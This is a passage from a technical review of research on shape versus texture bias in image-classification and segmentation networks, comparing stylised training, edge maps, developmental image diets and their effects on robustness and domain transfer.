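Here P_max is the strength of the image's strongest frequency, t is the simulated age in months, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. With β = 0.0001, a young child with half an adult's sensitivity would lose every frequency weaker than 1/20,000 of the strongest. This step removes faint frequencies whether they carry coarse or fine detail, whereas blur weakens all fine detail. Finally, the program mixes the colour picture with a greyscale copy, and the share of colour grows with age.

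Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, and also on ImageNet and a 280,000-image version of ecoset. They trained every network for 300 passes through the data. In three versions of the diet, simulated time advances by four, two or one months per pass, so 25 years take 75, 150 or 300 passes.

On ecoset, the ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest version, DVD-P, reached 70% and was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%. The middle one, DVD-B, reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest, DVD-S, reached 90%, about the level of young children. These shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. The versions also differ in their contrast settings, so the differences between them may not come only from the length of the simulated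 childhood.

Eight other architectures also gained shape bias. The comparison networks received the same conventional augmentations, including some blur. The researchers avoided small crops for all of them because they damage global shape, so small crops can't explain the difference.

### Which part of the diet matters

Lu and colleagues trained networks on each possible combination of the three steps to separate their effects. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for all three steps together. Blur alone produced 41%, and blur with reduced colour produced 44%. Each figure comes from a single network, but the gap between contrast and blur is wide. The researchers suggest that strong low frequencies carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones add little more than faint texture.

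Another control kept the same degraded images but shuffled their order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order had a clearly higher shape bias than the one trained in shuffled order. The order of the images therefore matters as well as their variety. The experiments on stylised images left this question open.

Lu and colleagues also used a test in which the arrangement of a natural scene forms a hidden shape, such as a bird made of clouds. DVD-S identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred images. This is better evidence that a network uses global shape than a cue-conflict score, because the parts of the scene don't look like parts of the object. But it supports only the strongest version of the diet, since DVD-P identified 16.4%, little better than the stylised network.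 Squinting often makes such hidden shapes easier to see, so training on blurred images may help with this particular test.

DVD-S also beat three large commercial and open models, the best of which, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 21.2%. Lu and colleagues say they prompted these models to look for the shape. But in the prompt they print, they ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and don't mention a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene may have been doing a different task.

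On severely degraded images, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Shape probably doesn't explain all of this. JPEG compression works largely by discarding weak frequencies, much as the contrast step does, so DVD-B had already trained on similar images. The contrast step alone also accounted for most of the robustness and shape bias, so either could be a by-product of the other, or both could result from learning to ignore faint detail.

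### Withholding detail or making it useless

Stylisation makes fine detail unreliable throughout training, whereas the developmental diet hides much of the detail at first and later restores it unchanged. By the end, fur predicts "cat" as well as it does in unaltered images, and the training doesn't penalise a network for using it.

DVD-B had a strong shape bias after about 10 passes, at a simulated age of 20 months, and largely kept it as the images became clear. In the line-drawing experiment by Li and colleagues, some preference for shape also remained after training on colour photographs. Stylised networks, by contrast, lost their preference for shape when researchers fine-tuned them on photographs.

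The size of the change may explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues' stylised network classified only 60% of photographs correctly, so a sudden switch to photographs leaves many errors that the network can correct by using texture. When the detail returns gradually, the network may already classify most images correctly, so training changes it less. One could test this by using AdaIN's α setting to reduce stylisation slowly from full to none during training, which Lu and colleagues did not try.

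The two methods also leave different shortcuts available. Repainting changes large patches of colour as well as fine patterns, whereas the diet leaves strong, coarse features in place from the start, including the light and dark areas of a typical background. A network could learn to rely on those features early, and what it learns early seems to persist. Lu and colleagues' network identified the scene less often than other networks in the hidden-shape test, which is some evidence that it did not rely on the background, but they did not look for frequency shortcuts.

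### Large data sets and language

Networks may also learn to use shape by training on far more images. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 1,038 networks on objects whose outlines they had broken into short line segments or dots. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's features, using a few similar images. Accuracy rose with the number of images in the network's original training set (a correlation of 0.81), and architecture mattered much less. Only networks trained on about 5 billion images came close to human accuracy. People were still right half the time with 35% of the fragments left. But many of the largest data sets pair images with captions, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of size and language.

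The same researchers trained small networks on ImageNet photographs mixed with fragmented objects. These networks had a higher shape bias than a network trained on stylised images, but lost a little accuracy on colour pictures. People recognise objects more easily from line segments than from dots because the segments show which way the contour runs. The stylised network's advantage for segments was barely half as large as people's, another sign that its high shape bias does not reflect using contours as people do.

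Networks trained with captions tend to have a moderate preference for shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model that produces the answer. When asked to choose a category, these models had shape biases of 53% to 74%. CLIP, the image network inside many of them, had about 60%. The combined models differed from their image networks by at most 10 percentage points, so most of the preference was already present in the image network.

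Changing the wording of the prompt, without retraining, also moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy.

A network can learn shape without captions. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, solved 61.1% of the visual anagrams that Doshi and colleagues used to test the arrangement of parts, while a transformer trained on class labels solved 23.6%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* used separate shape and texture images and also found a preference for shape in DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, about 100 times as many as ImageNet has, so its success could come from the data, the training task or both.

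Language can also guide training without captions. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen language model a description of each class, then penalised an image network when the similarities between its image features did not match those between the descriptions. The network shifted clearly towards shape on cue-conflict images, although the training photographs were unchanged. But when every class in the training data had its own colour tint, accuracy rose only from 16.5% to 18.2%, so the descriptions evidently did little to stop the network from using this very easy shortcut.

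Larger models do not reliably fix shortcuts either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models that differ only in the size of their image network. The larger models were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on a test with misleading surroundings they did better in 12 and worse in 13. More training data helped more consistently. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

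### When an augmentation moves a network towards shape

An augmentation raises shape bias mainly when it damages texture more than outlines. Noise, colour distortion and the removal of faint detail all do this, and all raised the bias. Small crops damage outlines more than texture, and lower it. Standard recipes often combine blur and cropping, which have opposite effects on shape bias, so a method's name is a poor guide to its effect.

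The effect of these augmentations also depends on how many ordinary photographs remain. Hermann and colleagues first applied colour distortion, blur and noise each to half of the images. When they raised the share to three quarters, the shape bias passed 50%. If the program selected images for each augmentation independently, the proportion that received none of the three fell from 12.5% to about 2%. Mixing in ordinary photographs similarly weakened the effect of stylised images.

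The timing of those photographs can change the result. Clean images at the end of training removed the preference for shape in one case and left most of it in another. The two cases differ in how suddenly training switched to clean images, the data, the learning rate and the kind of image damage. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

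## Edge maps compared with stylised images

Training on stylised images raises a network's shape bias but also exposes it to more varied surface textures, and either could explain the robustness that Geirhos and colleagues credited to shape. To separate the two effects, researchers need training images that increase shape bias without adding that variety. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps, which are black-and-white pictures of the contours in a photograph.

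### Taking stylisation apart

They worked with 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including tabby cats, teapots and pretzels. The set has only 25,784 training photographs, which let them train many networks. The main one was a ResNet-18. To make the edge maps, an already trained edge detector scored each pixel from 0 to 255 for how strongly it belonged to a contour, and the researchers turned every score into either black or white. They then prepared five kinds of training image:

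- photographs
- edge maps
- stylised photographs, repainted in the styles of paintings as in Stylized-ImageNet
- stylised edges, which are edge maps repainted in the same way
- a blend, in which each pixel is the average of a photograph and its stylised edge map

Stylised edges have contours and varied surfaces but none of the photograph's texture. The blend puts that texture back. Another network was trained first on edge maps and then on stylised photographs.

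The photograph network trained in the usual way. Most of the others made 75 passes through their own images, then 75 more through an equal mix of those images and photographs. In the second stage, edge maps (plain or stylised) lowered accuracy on photographs, so the researchers gave errors on the edge maps only a hundredth of the weight. After training, all the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. This makes their scores on corrupted photographs easier to compare than those from 2018, when clean accuracy varied widely.

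### Patch shuffling as a measure of shape use

Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers on cue-conflict images and also used patch shuffling, which Burgert and colleagues later used to disrupt shape. The more a network depends on the arrangement of an object's parts, the more accuracy it should lose when the patches are shuffled. Mummadi's team shuffled only the 644 photographs that all the networks had classified correctly, so every network started from 100%. Random guessing would score 5%.

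| Training images | 2×2 squares | 4×4 squares | 8×8 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.6% | 41.9% | 31.2% |
| Stylised photographs | 75.8% | 35.6% | 18.5% |
| Edge maps | 73.3% | 28.4% | 11.2% |
| Stylised edges | 66.8% | 28.7% | 12.9% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 71.1% | 23.8% | 10.3% |

Shuffling the images reduced the edge network's accuracy more than the stylised network's, which suggests that the edge network relied more on shape. But a network trained on edge maps may also be especially sensitive to the false edges that shuffling creates.

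The score also changes for reasons that have little to do with learning an object's form. All the networks in this table were trained with style randomisation, which randomly changes channel means and spreads. On a slightly different set of test images, adding style randomisation to ordinary training cut accuracy on shuffled 4×4 squares from 67% to 42%, even though the network had seen no edge maps or paintings. The network had probably learned to rely less on texture, which is most of what remains after shuffling.

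Shape-bias scores based on shuffled images also depend on how the images are cut. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) calculates a shape-bias score from a network's accuracy on smoothed images, which keep mainly shape, and on shuffled images, which keep mainly texture. It compares this score with the cue-conflict score across 43 networks using rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.27 when the images were cut into an 8×8 grid of squares and about 0.9 when they were cut into irregular pieces. Vision transformers also divide their input into a grid of squares, which may be why shuffling squares is a poor test for them.

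### Shape answers and corrupted photographs

The next table has the main result. The counts come from the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belong to the 20 classes, and the shape bias is calculated from those counts. Accuracy on corrupted photographs is an average over 15 kinds of damage at five strengths.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted photographs |
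|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Blend of stylised edges and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

The edge network gave four times as many shape answers as the photograph network but was nearly 3 points less accurate on corrupted photographs, which is evidence against the idea that using shape makes a network robust. Repainting the edge maps kept the contours and added only varied surfaces, yet it raised accuracy by almost 10 points. Blending the photographs back in then cut the shape answers from 55 to 22 but produced the most robust network.

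Mummadi and colleagues say that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs. The edge network does give more shape answers, but its shape bias by the usual ratio is lower, at 75% compared with 94% for the stylised network. A higher ratio doesn't consistently go with greater robustness. The stylised network has the highest ratio and is one of the two most robust, but the edge network has a far higher ratio than the photograph network and is less robust, and the blend has a far lower ratio than the stylised network and is slightly more robust.

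The network was nearly as robust when the researchers took the styles from other photographs in the same 20 classes instead of from paintings. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for pictures of materials. The researchers also varied the share of the photograph in the blend. Networks did best at intermediate shares and worse when the photograph made up very little or nearly all of the image.

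They conclude that stylisation is a strong form of data augmentation. It varies an image's appearance while keeping it fairly close to a natural photograph, which encourages the network to learn robust features, whether or not those features describe shape. On this view, the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

### How equal the training was

The networks differed in style randomisation as well as in their images. The edge network's scores match those of a version with style randomisation, while the photograph network's match a version without it. This inflates the difference in how often the two networks named the shape. Without style randomisation, the edge network named the shape in 155 of a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images, compared with 144 for the stylised network and 63 for the photograph network. So the edge network still used shape much more than the photograph network,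 but only slightly more than the stylised network.

Edge maps also had less weight in training than stylised images. In its last 75 passes, the edge network learned almost entirely from photographs, while the stylised network kept learning from stylised images at full weight. This difference can't explain why plain edge maps failed, because stylised edges had the same low weight and still brought a large gain. It could explain some of the 6-point gap between stylised edges and stylised photographs.

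The network trained on edge maps and then on stylised photographs gave many more shape answers than the stylised network but was 6 points less robust. Mummadi and colleagues treat this as evidence against the shape explanation, but the network may just have had too little stylised training, since only one of its two stages used stylised images.

### More classes and other networks

That last problem weakens the extension to 200 ImageNet classes, which again used a ResNet-18. There were 880 suitable cue-conflict images, and all the networks had about 70% clean accuracy.

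| Training images, 200 classes | Shape answers (of 880) | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90 | 35.8% |
| Stylised photographs | 273 | 52.4% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 337 | 47.7% |

In the larger test, too, networks that gave more shape answers were not necessarily more robust. But this test left out plain edge maps, stylised edges and the blend, which had provided the clearest comparisons on 20 classes, so it compared only networks with different amounts of stylised training.

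The repeats with other networks on 20 classes are more useful. For DenseNet-121, the researchers added a blend of photographs with plain edge maps.

| Training images, DenseNet-121 | Shape answers (of 400) | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 55 | 62.7% |
| Edge maps | 167 | 60.2% |
| Photographs blended with plain edge maps | 69 | 65.0% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edges | 118 | 79.0% |
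| Stylised photographs | 154 | 80.3% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 219 | 77.7% |

The two blends contain the same photographs and contours and differ only in the painted surfaces, which added 14 points. The higher-scoring network also gave more shape answers, so this pair alone can't show whether greater use of shape explains the gain. But the edge network gave more shape answers than either and was the least robust of the six.

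ResNet-50, the compact network MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation gave similar results. Across all five networks, training on stylised photographs raised accuracy on corrupted images by 13 to 20 points, while training on edge maps lowered it by between half a point and 7 points. The ranking by shape use was less consistent, because in MobileNetV2 and the altered ResNet-18 the edge network gave fewer shape answers than the stylised one. In the comparison that matters most to the argument, the edge network always gave more shape answers than the photograph network.

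### The kind of shape that edge maps teach

Edge maps may be a poor way to teach shape. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) argue that edges alone give little useful information about the shape of a partly hidden object. They also say that Mummadi and colleagues tested too few kinds of image corruption, and that only frost, among those tested, is common in nature. This second criticism is unfair, because Mummadi and colleagues' average covers 15 corruptions, including snow and fog.

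The average hides differences between the two networks on individual distortions. The edge network did better than the photograph network on speckle noise (67.8% compared with 61.3%) and slightly better on Gaussian blur. It did worse on frost (61.0% compared with 66.6%) and pixelation (70.9% compared with 78.5%). Frost adds contours that don't belong to the object, and pixelation breaks contours into steps. A network that had learned to follow thin, clean lines could fail on both even though it was using shape.

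The experiment therefore rules out the general claim that any greater use of shape makes a network robust. Using an object's overall form may still help, but neither cue-conflict images nor shuffled patches measure that use well. There is little sign that this explains the effect of stylisation, though, since Doshi and colleagues found that stylised training hardly changed how well networks used the arrangement of parts.

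Edge maps also look very unlike photographs, so the edge network may have done badly for that reason alone. Kihara and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on the full ImageNet. As in their event-camera experiment, they trained a ResNet-34 on photographs, guided by the outputs of a second network, but this time the second network had learned from edge maps. For comparison, they trained one network on photographs and stylised images together and another on photographs with added noise. The last column of the table gives accuracy on test photographs with very high-frequency noise.

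| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | Clean photographs | High-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21% | 73.9% | 44.3% |
| Photographs, guided by an edge-map network | 27% | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| Photographs, guided by an event-camera network | 38% | 69.7% | 57.5% |
| Photographs with noise | 26% | 74.4% | 58.2% |
| Photographs and stylised images | 43% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

Guidance from edge maps again raised the shape bias and lowered robustness, although the network never trained on the edge maps themselves. The network trained with noise had almost the same shape bias as the edge-guided one and was 23 points more accurate. The stylised network did even better, even though it had not trained on noise.

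These results separate shape bias from robustness less clearly than the 2021 experiment does, because the edge-guided network gained only 6 points of shape bias and the stylised network gained both shape bias and robustness. The event-camera result shows that two sources of contour information can have opposite effects on robustness to noise. Compared with the ordinary network, the network guided by event-camera data kept more of its accuracy under JPEG compression but less under heavy pixelation.

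### Stylised and synthetic images

More recent work on stylisation confirms the gain in robustness but does not show that shape causes it. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined style transfer with a million synthetic images from a diffusion model. They chose styles at random from 1,000 paintings during training instead of making one fixed stylised copy of each image. They also tested TrivialAugment, which applies one random change of geometry or colour to each image. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs.

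| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Style transfer | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic images | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| All three | 71.6% | 48.0% |

Style transfer also raised accuracy on clean images, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on TinyImageNet. Siedel and colleagues think it replaces the flawed textures of synthetic images, so the network learns from their shapes instead. They did not measure shape bias, and TrivialAugment alone brought a larger gain without targeting texture. This fits the view that varied appearance matters most but doesn't prove it, since Hermann and colleagues found that colour changes can raise shape bias too.

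The study also helps to test the idea that the images should stay close to natural photographs. Siedel and colleagues measured this closeness, which Mummadi and colleagues had not done. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For CIFAR-100, the synthetic images had a distance of 3.3 from the real ones before stylisation. Accuracy and robustness peaked with 40% to 50% of the synthetic images stylised, at distances of roughly 10 to 13. When the researchers trained a network for TinyImageNet on synthetic images alone, it was most robust with every image stylised (a distance of 39) but most accurate on clean images with 80% stylised (a distance of 29).

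Training images can therefore differ a lot from photographs before they stop helping. How different they should be depends on the data and on whether the aim is clean accuracy or robustness. Describing them as "near" natural images is too vague to predict which augmentations will work.

### Correlations across many networks

Heinert and colleagues compared 43 networks, including CNNs, transformers and models trained with captions, and found a rank correlation of 0.79 between shape bias and robustness. They defined robustness as the share of accuracy that a network keeps under changes such as noise, blur and low contrast. The result counts against the idea that shape bias is only a by-product, because a by-product should be a poor guide to robustness across differently trained networks.

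Another score predicted robustness even better:

$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

Here Q_S is accuracy on the smoothed images, Q_T is accuracy on the images shuffled in irregular pieces, and Q_O is accuracy on the originals. ResNet-101 scored 32.6%, 84.8% and 98.9% respectively, which gives an R of 0.59. The rank correlation between R and robustness was 0.95. By this measure, robustness goes with being able to use either cue alone rather than preferring shape. But smoothing and shuffling also damage an image, so it is not surprising that accuracy on these images predicts accuracy on other damaged images.

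As in Doshi and colleagues' comparison, differences in size, design and training data could explain the link between shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided much of this problem by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. Shape bias did not predict robustness overall, and it fell as accuracy on ordinary photographs rose. The table shows six of the networks. PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other artificial patterns, and DeepAugment distorts them by altering the features inside an image-processing network. The last column is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

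| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 62% |
| Original training | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% |
| PixMix | 26% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 68% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 79% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 53% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 66% |

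PixMix produced a much more robust network than the original training, though its shape bias was only 5 points higher. Strong adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias but made accuracy on corrupted photographs far worse. The stylised network looks slightly worse than the original by raw accuracy but clearly better by the share of its accuracy it keeps, so part of the disagreement with Heinert and colleagues may come from how each group defines robustness. Even when the networks are ranked by the share they keep, the ranking doesn't follow their shape bias.

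Gavrikov and Keuper point out that their correlations can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. The adversarially trained networks behaved differently from the rest. Among the others, networks with a higher shape bias tended to be moderately better at recognising sketches, paintings and stylised images, but not more robust to image corruptions.

Golpayegani and colleagues found a similar split. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations and tested it on 17 altered sets of images. Five sets changed the style, for example by reducing objects to silhouettes, and the other 12 added noise, blur or similar damage. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the style changes and fell on the damaged images. But shifting the training images sideways raised accuracy on both, from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style changes and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the damaged images.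 Each augmented training set was twice the size of the original, so extra training may account for some of that gain.

In both studies, the link between shape bias and performance under style changes also comes partly from the choice of test images. One of Golpayegani and colleagues' five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images they used to calculate shape bias, so every correct shape answer counts towards both scores. Gavrikov and Keuper's tests include stylised photographs, which favour a network trained on such images.

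## Transfer to drawings, paintings and street scenes

A drawing of a giraffe has roughly the outline of a real giraffe but none of its surface detail. If stylised training teaches a network to use shape, it should therefore help with drawings, paintings and other kinds of picture missing from the training data. Researchers call each kind of picture a "domain" and the ability to cope with a new one "domain generalisation".

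### Leaving out one kind of picture

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, used PACS, a set of 9,991 images in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Each domain has the same seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three domains and tested it on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. During training, they stylised each image with a probability of 10%, using AdaIN at full strength. The styles came from the Painter by Numbers collection, from the other training domains or from the image's own domain. The table compares the results with those of MMLD, the earlier method with the best average.

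| Source of styles | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter by Numbers | 96.3% | 84.6% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| Other training domains | 96.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Same domain | 96.5% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.5% |
| No stylisation (MMLD) | 96.1% | 81.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% | 81.8% |

MMLD differs from the other methods in more than its lack of stylisation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of stylisation. Somavarapu and colleagues give a direct comparison only for sketches. Their network scored 65.7% with no augmentation, 71.9% with mirroring, cropping and colour changes, and 78.9% when they added stylisation to these. Stylisation added 7 points, compared with 6.2 for the other three augmentations together.

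The left-out domain was not always new to the network. All the networks started with weights trained on ImageNet, which helps explain the 96% on photographs. Networks trained on images stylised with Painter by Numbers had also seen the styles of paintings before being tested on them. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) takes styles only from the training domains, partly so that competing methods have the same information.

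Even then, paintings can influence the results through the style-transfer program, because the standard version of AdaIN was trained on them. When Somavarapu and colleagues retrained the program without the left-out domain, accuracy on art fell from 83.2% to 80.3%. But accuracy on sketches fell almost as much, even though the standard program had not been trained on sketches, so the retrained program may just have been worse.

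### Texture kept but given less weight

To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers made cue-conflict images by adding textures to PACS sketches. They used only sketches and textures that every network they compared could recognise separately. They measured each network's shape bias, then froze the network and fitted two simple classifiers to its final features, one to identify the shape and one to identify the texture.

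| Training | Shape bias | Shape named from features | Texture named from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 26.4% | 63.8% |
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| Ordinary augmentation and stylisation | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% |

Stylisation more than tripled the network's shape bias, but the network seems to have kept its texture information, since the last column fell by only 0.3 points. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that the last layer learns to ignore texture information that the earlier layers still provide. This fits the evidence that networks can change their preferences by reweighting existing features. The 6-point rise in the shape column suggests that the features themselves also became more informative about shape.

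The texture result is less informative than it looks, because scores so close to 100% could hide a real loss of texture information. Texture is evidently very easy to extract from these images, since the classifier named it correctly 63.8% of the time even when the network had random weights, compared with about 14% for guessing. The stylised network's classifications also still matched the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

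### Styles that resemble the test images

In PACS, accuracy depended strongly on the source of the styles. When the test domain was sketches, taking styles only from cartoons gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for art paintings and 74.0% for photographs. When the test domain was art, photographs were the best source, at 83.3%, compared with 79.8% for sketches and 78.2% for cartoons. These differences suggest that repainting does more than make texture useless, because otherwise any varied set of styles should work about equally well.

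Cartoons and sketches both have drawn lines and flat areas, so cartoons look more like sketches than photographs do. Photographs and paintings share richer shading. Some of the gain may come from the training images looking more like the test images, which would help even a network that had learned nothing new about shape. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the much larger Painter by Numbers collection gave 78.9% on sketches. A shortcut that two domains happen to share can also raise the score, as in the tests with filtered cats.

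Transfer was worse when the researchers repainted every training image than when they repainted fewer. Average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.3%, and accuracy on cartoons from 78.8% to 72.1%. Texture is least useful to a network trained only on repainted images, but its training also includes no unaltered cartoons, sketches or photographs.

*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) applies the same kind of augmentation to computer-generated images. It gives the usual reason, that making texture harder to use should push a network towards cues that hold across domains, but it names spatial layout as well as shape among those cues. Layout is different from shape, because a network that has learned that cars appear in the lower half of the picture could do well on new street photographs without recognising the shape of a car.

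### Street scenes in several styles at once

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, person or sky. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues tested stylised training on this task in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025). Their main data set was Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training photographs of streets and 19 classes. They trained a CNN called DeepLabV3+ and a transformer called SegFormer from random weights, so their results can't depend on earlier training on photographs.

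They repainted either the whole image in one style or separate areas in different styles. To make the areas, a program scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point. Each resulting cell takes its style from its own painting. The borders between cells don't follow the borders between objects, so a sudden change of surface no longer marks the edge of a car.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes. If a road covers 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the score for roads is 80/120, or 67%.

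The researchers measured shape bias with a version of Heinert and colleagues' method, which compares scores on smoothed images, which keep mainly shape, with scores on shuffled images, which keep mainly texture. They scaled both scores to account for each test's difficulty. The table gives the results for the CNN.

| Training images | mIoU, original photographs | mIoU, smoothed | mIoU, shuffled | Shape bias |
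|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 74.4% | 19.9% | 29.8% | 0.48 |
| Whole image in one style | 59.9% | 32.9% | 13.8% | 0.77 |
| 16 cells, all repainted | 63.4% | 41.4% | 15.9% | 0.79 |
| 16 cells, about half repainted | 71.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 0.66 |
| Smoothed photographs | 52.4% | 56.2% | 15.1% | 0.84 |

A common objection to shape-bias ratios is that they can rise just because a network gets worse at texture. The separate scores rule that out as the only cause here, because the network's score on smoothed images doubled with 16 repainted cells. Part of that gain could still reflect a greater tolerance of altered surfaces, since smoothing alters surfaces too.

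Stylisation also made the networks much more robust to image damage. Hamscher and colleagues calculated the average mIoU under noise, blur, low contrast and other damage as a share of the mIoU on clean photographs. This share rose from 27% to 54% for the CNN with 16 cells, and from 33% to 58% for the transformer with four cells. Part of the CNN's rise came from a lower score on clean photographs, but its average mIoU on damaged images also rose, from about 20% to 34%.

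Hamscher and colleagues report that shape bias and robustness rise together among the stylised networks, but several of their CNN results don't fit this pattern. Repainting whole images in one style raised the shape bias from 0.48 to 0.77 but barely changed robustness. Training on smoothed photographs gave an even higher shape bias and only a small gain in robustness, much as edge maps had in the 2021 experiment. A network trained on images with about three quarters of their 16 cells repainted had a shape bias of 0.68, yet it was more robust than one trained on images with four fully repainted cells, which had a shape bias of 0.79. For the CNN's robustness, having several surfaces in each picture seems to matter more than shape bias. The transformer did best with one style or four, so more variety is not always better.

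The researchers also tested adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes calculated to make the network misclassify an image. The most resistant CNNs were trained on images with only a quarter or half of their cells repainted, while whole-image stylisation made the CNN less resistant than ordinary training did. The stylised transformers kept about 80% of their accuracy, almost regardless of the perturbation's strength. When the perturbation was calculated to produce a particular wrong class, accuracy even rose as the perturbation grew. A larger perturbation should lower accuracy more, so the attack was probably missing the most harmful changes. It calculates the perturbation in a single step, and an attack that uses many small steps would be a harder test.

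Scores on clean photographs fell mainly for the rarer classes. With 16 cells, the CNN's score fell from 98.0% to 96.8% for roads, but from 59.7% to 33.9% for motorcycles and from 64.7% to 35.0% for trains. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that repainting makes motorcycles harder to tell from bicycles. On PASCAL Context, a more varied set of photographs, whole-image stylisation lowered the score for sheep by 22 points, and the researchers infer that a network needs the texture of sheep to segment them. But the score also fell by 22 points for boats and 20 for aeroplanes, neither of which has an obvious texture of its own.

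### The case for keeping texture

Hamscher and colleagues tested damaged versions of familiar kinds of scene. In *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) instead tested networks trained on video-game images on photographs of real streets. (This is not the group behind the REFINED-BIAS test.) They argue that the task requires texture because roads, pavements and grass verges have similar shapes and appear in similar places. Each of these surfaces also looks much the same in the game as in real photographs.

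They trained a network with a ResNet-101 encoder on frames from the game, on versions restyled with random ImageNet photographs, or on both. The table gives the network's mIoU on three sets of real street photographs and on SYNTHIA, another computer-generated set.

| Training | Cityscapes | BDD | Mapillary | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 36.1% | 31.4% | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| Stylised frames | 39.5% | 39.2% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
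| Both | 43.6% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| Both, with texture penalties | 47.6% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 39.4% |

Training on stylised frames alone gave better results than training on original frames on all three sets of real photographs, which partly supports the usual argument. It gave worse results on SYNTHIA, perhaps because the game's rendered surfaces resemble SYNTHIA's, which are also rendered. Training on both kinds of frame gave better results than training on either alone on all four sets.

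Both penalties in the last row apply to the correlations between a network's channels, the same statistics that represent texture in the cue-conflict images. One keeps the network's correlations on game frames close to those of a frozen ImageNet network, so that the network being trained doesn't become too specialised in the game's surfaces. The other makes the trained network's correlations on a restyled frame resemble those on the image that supplied the style.

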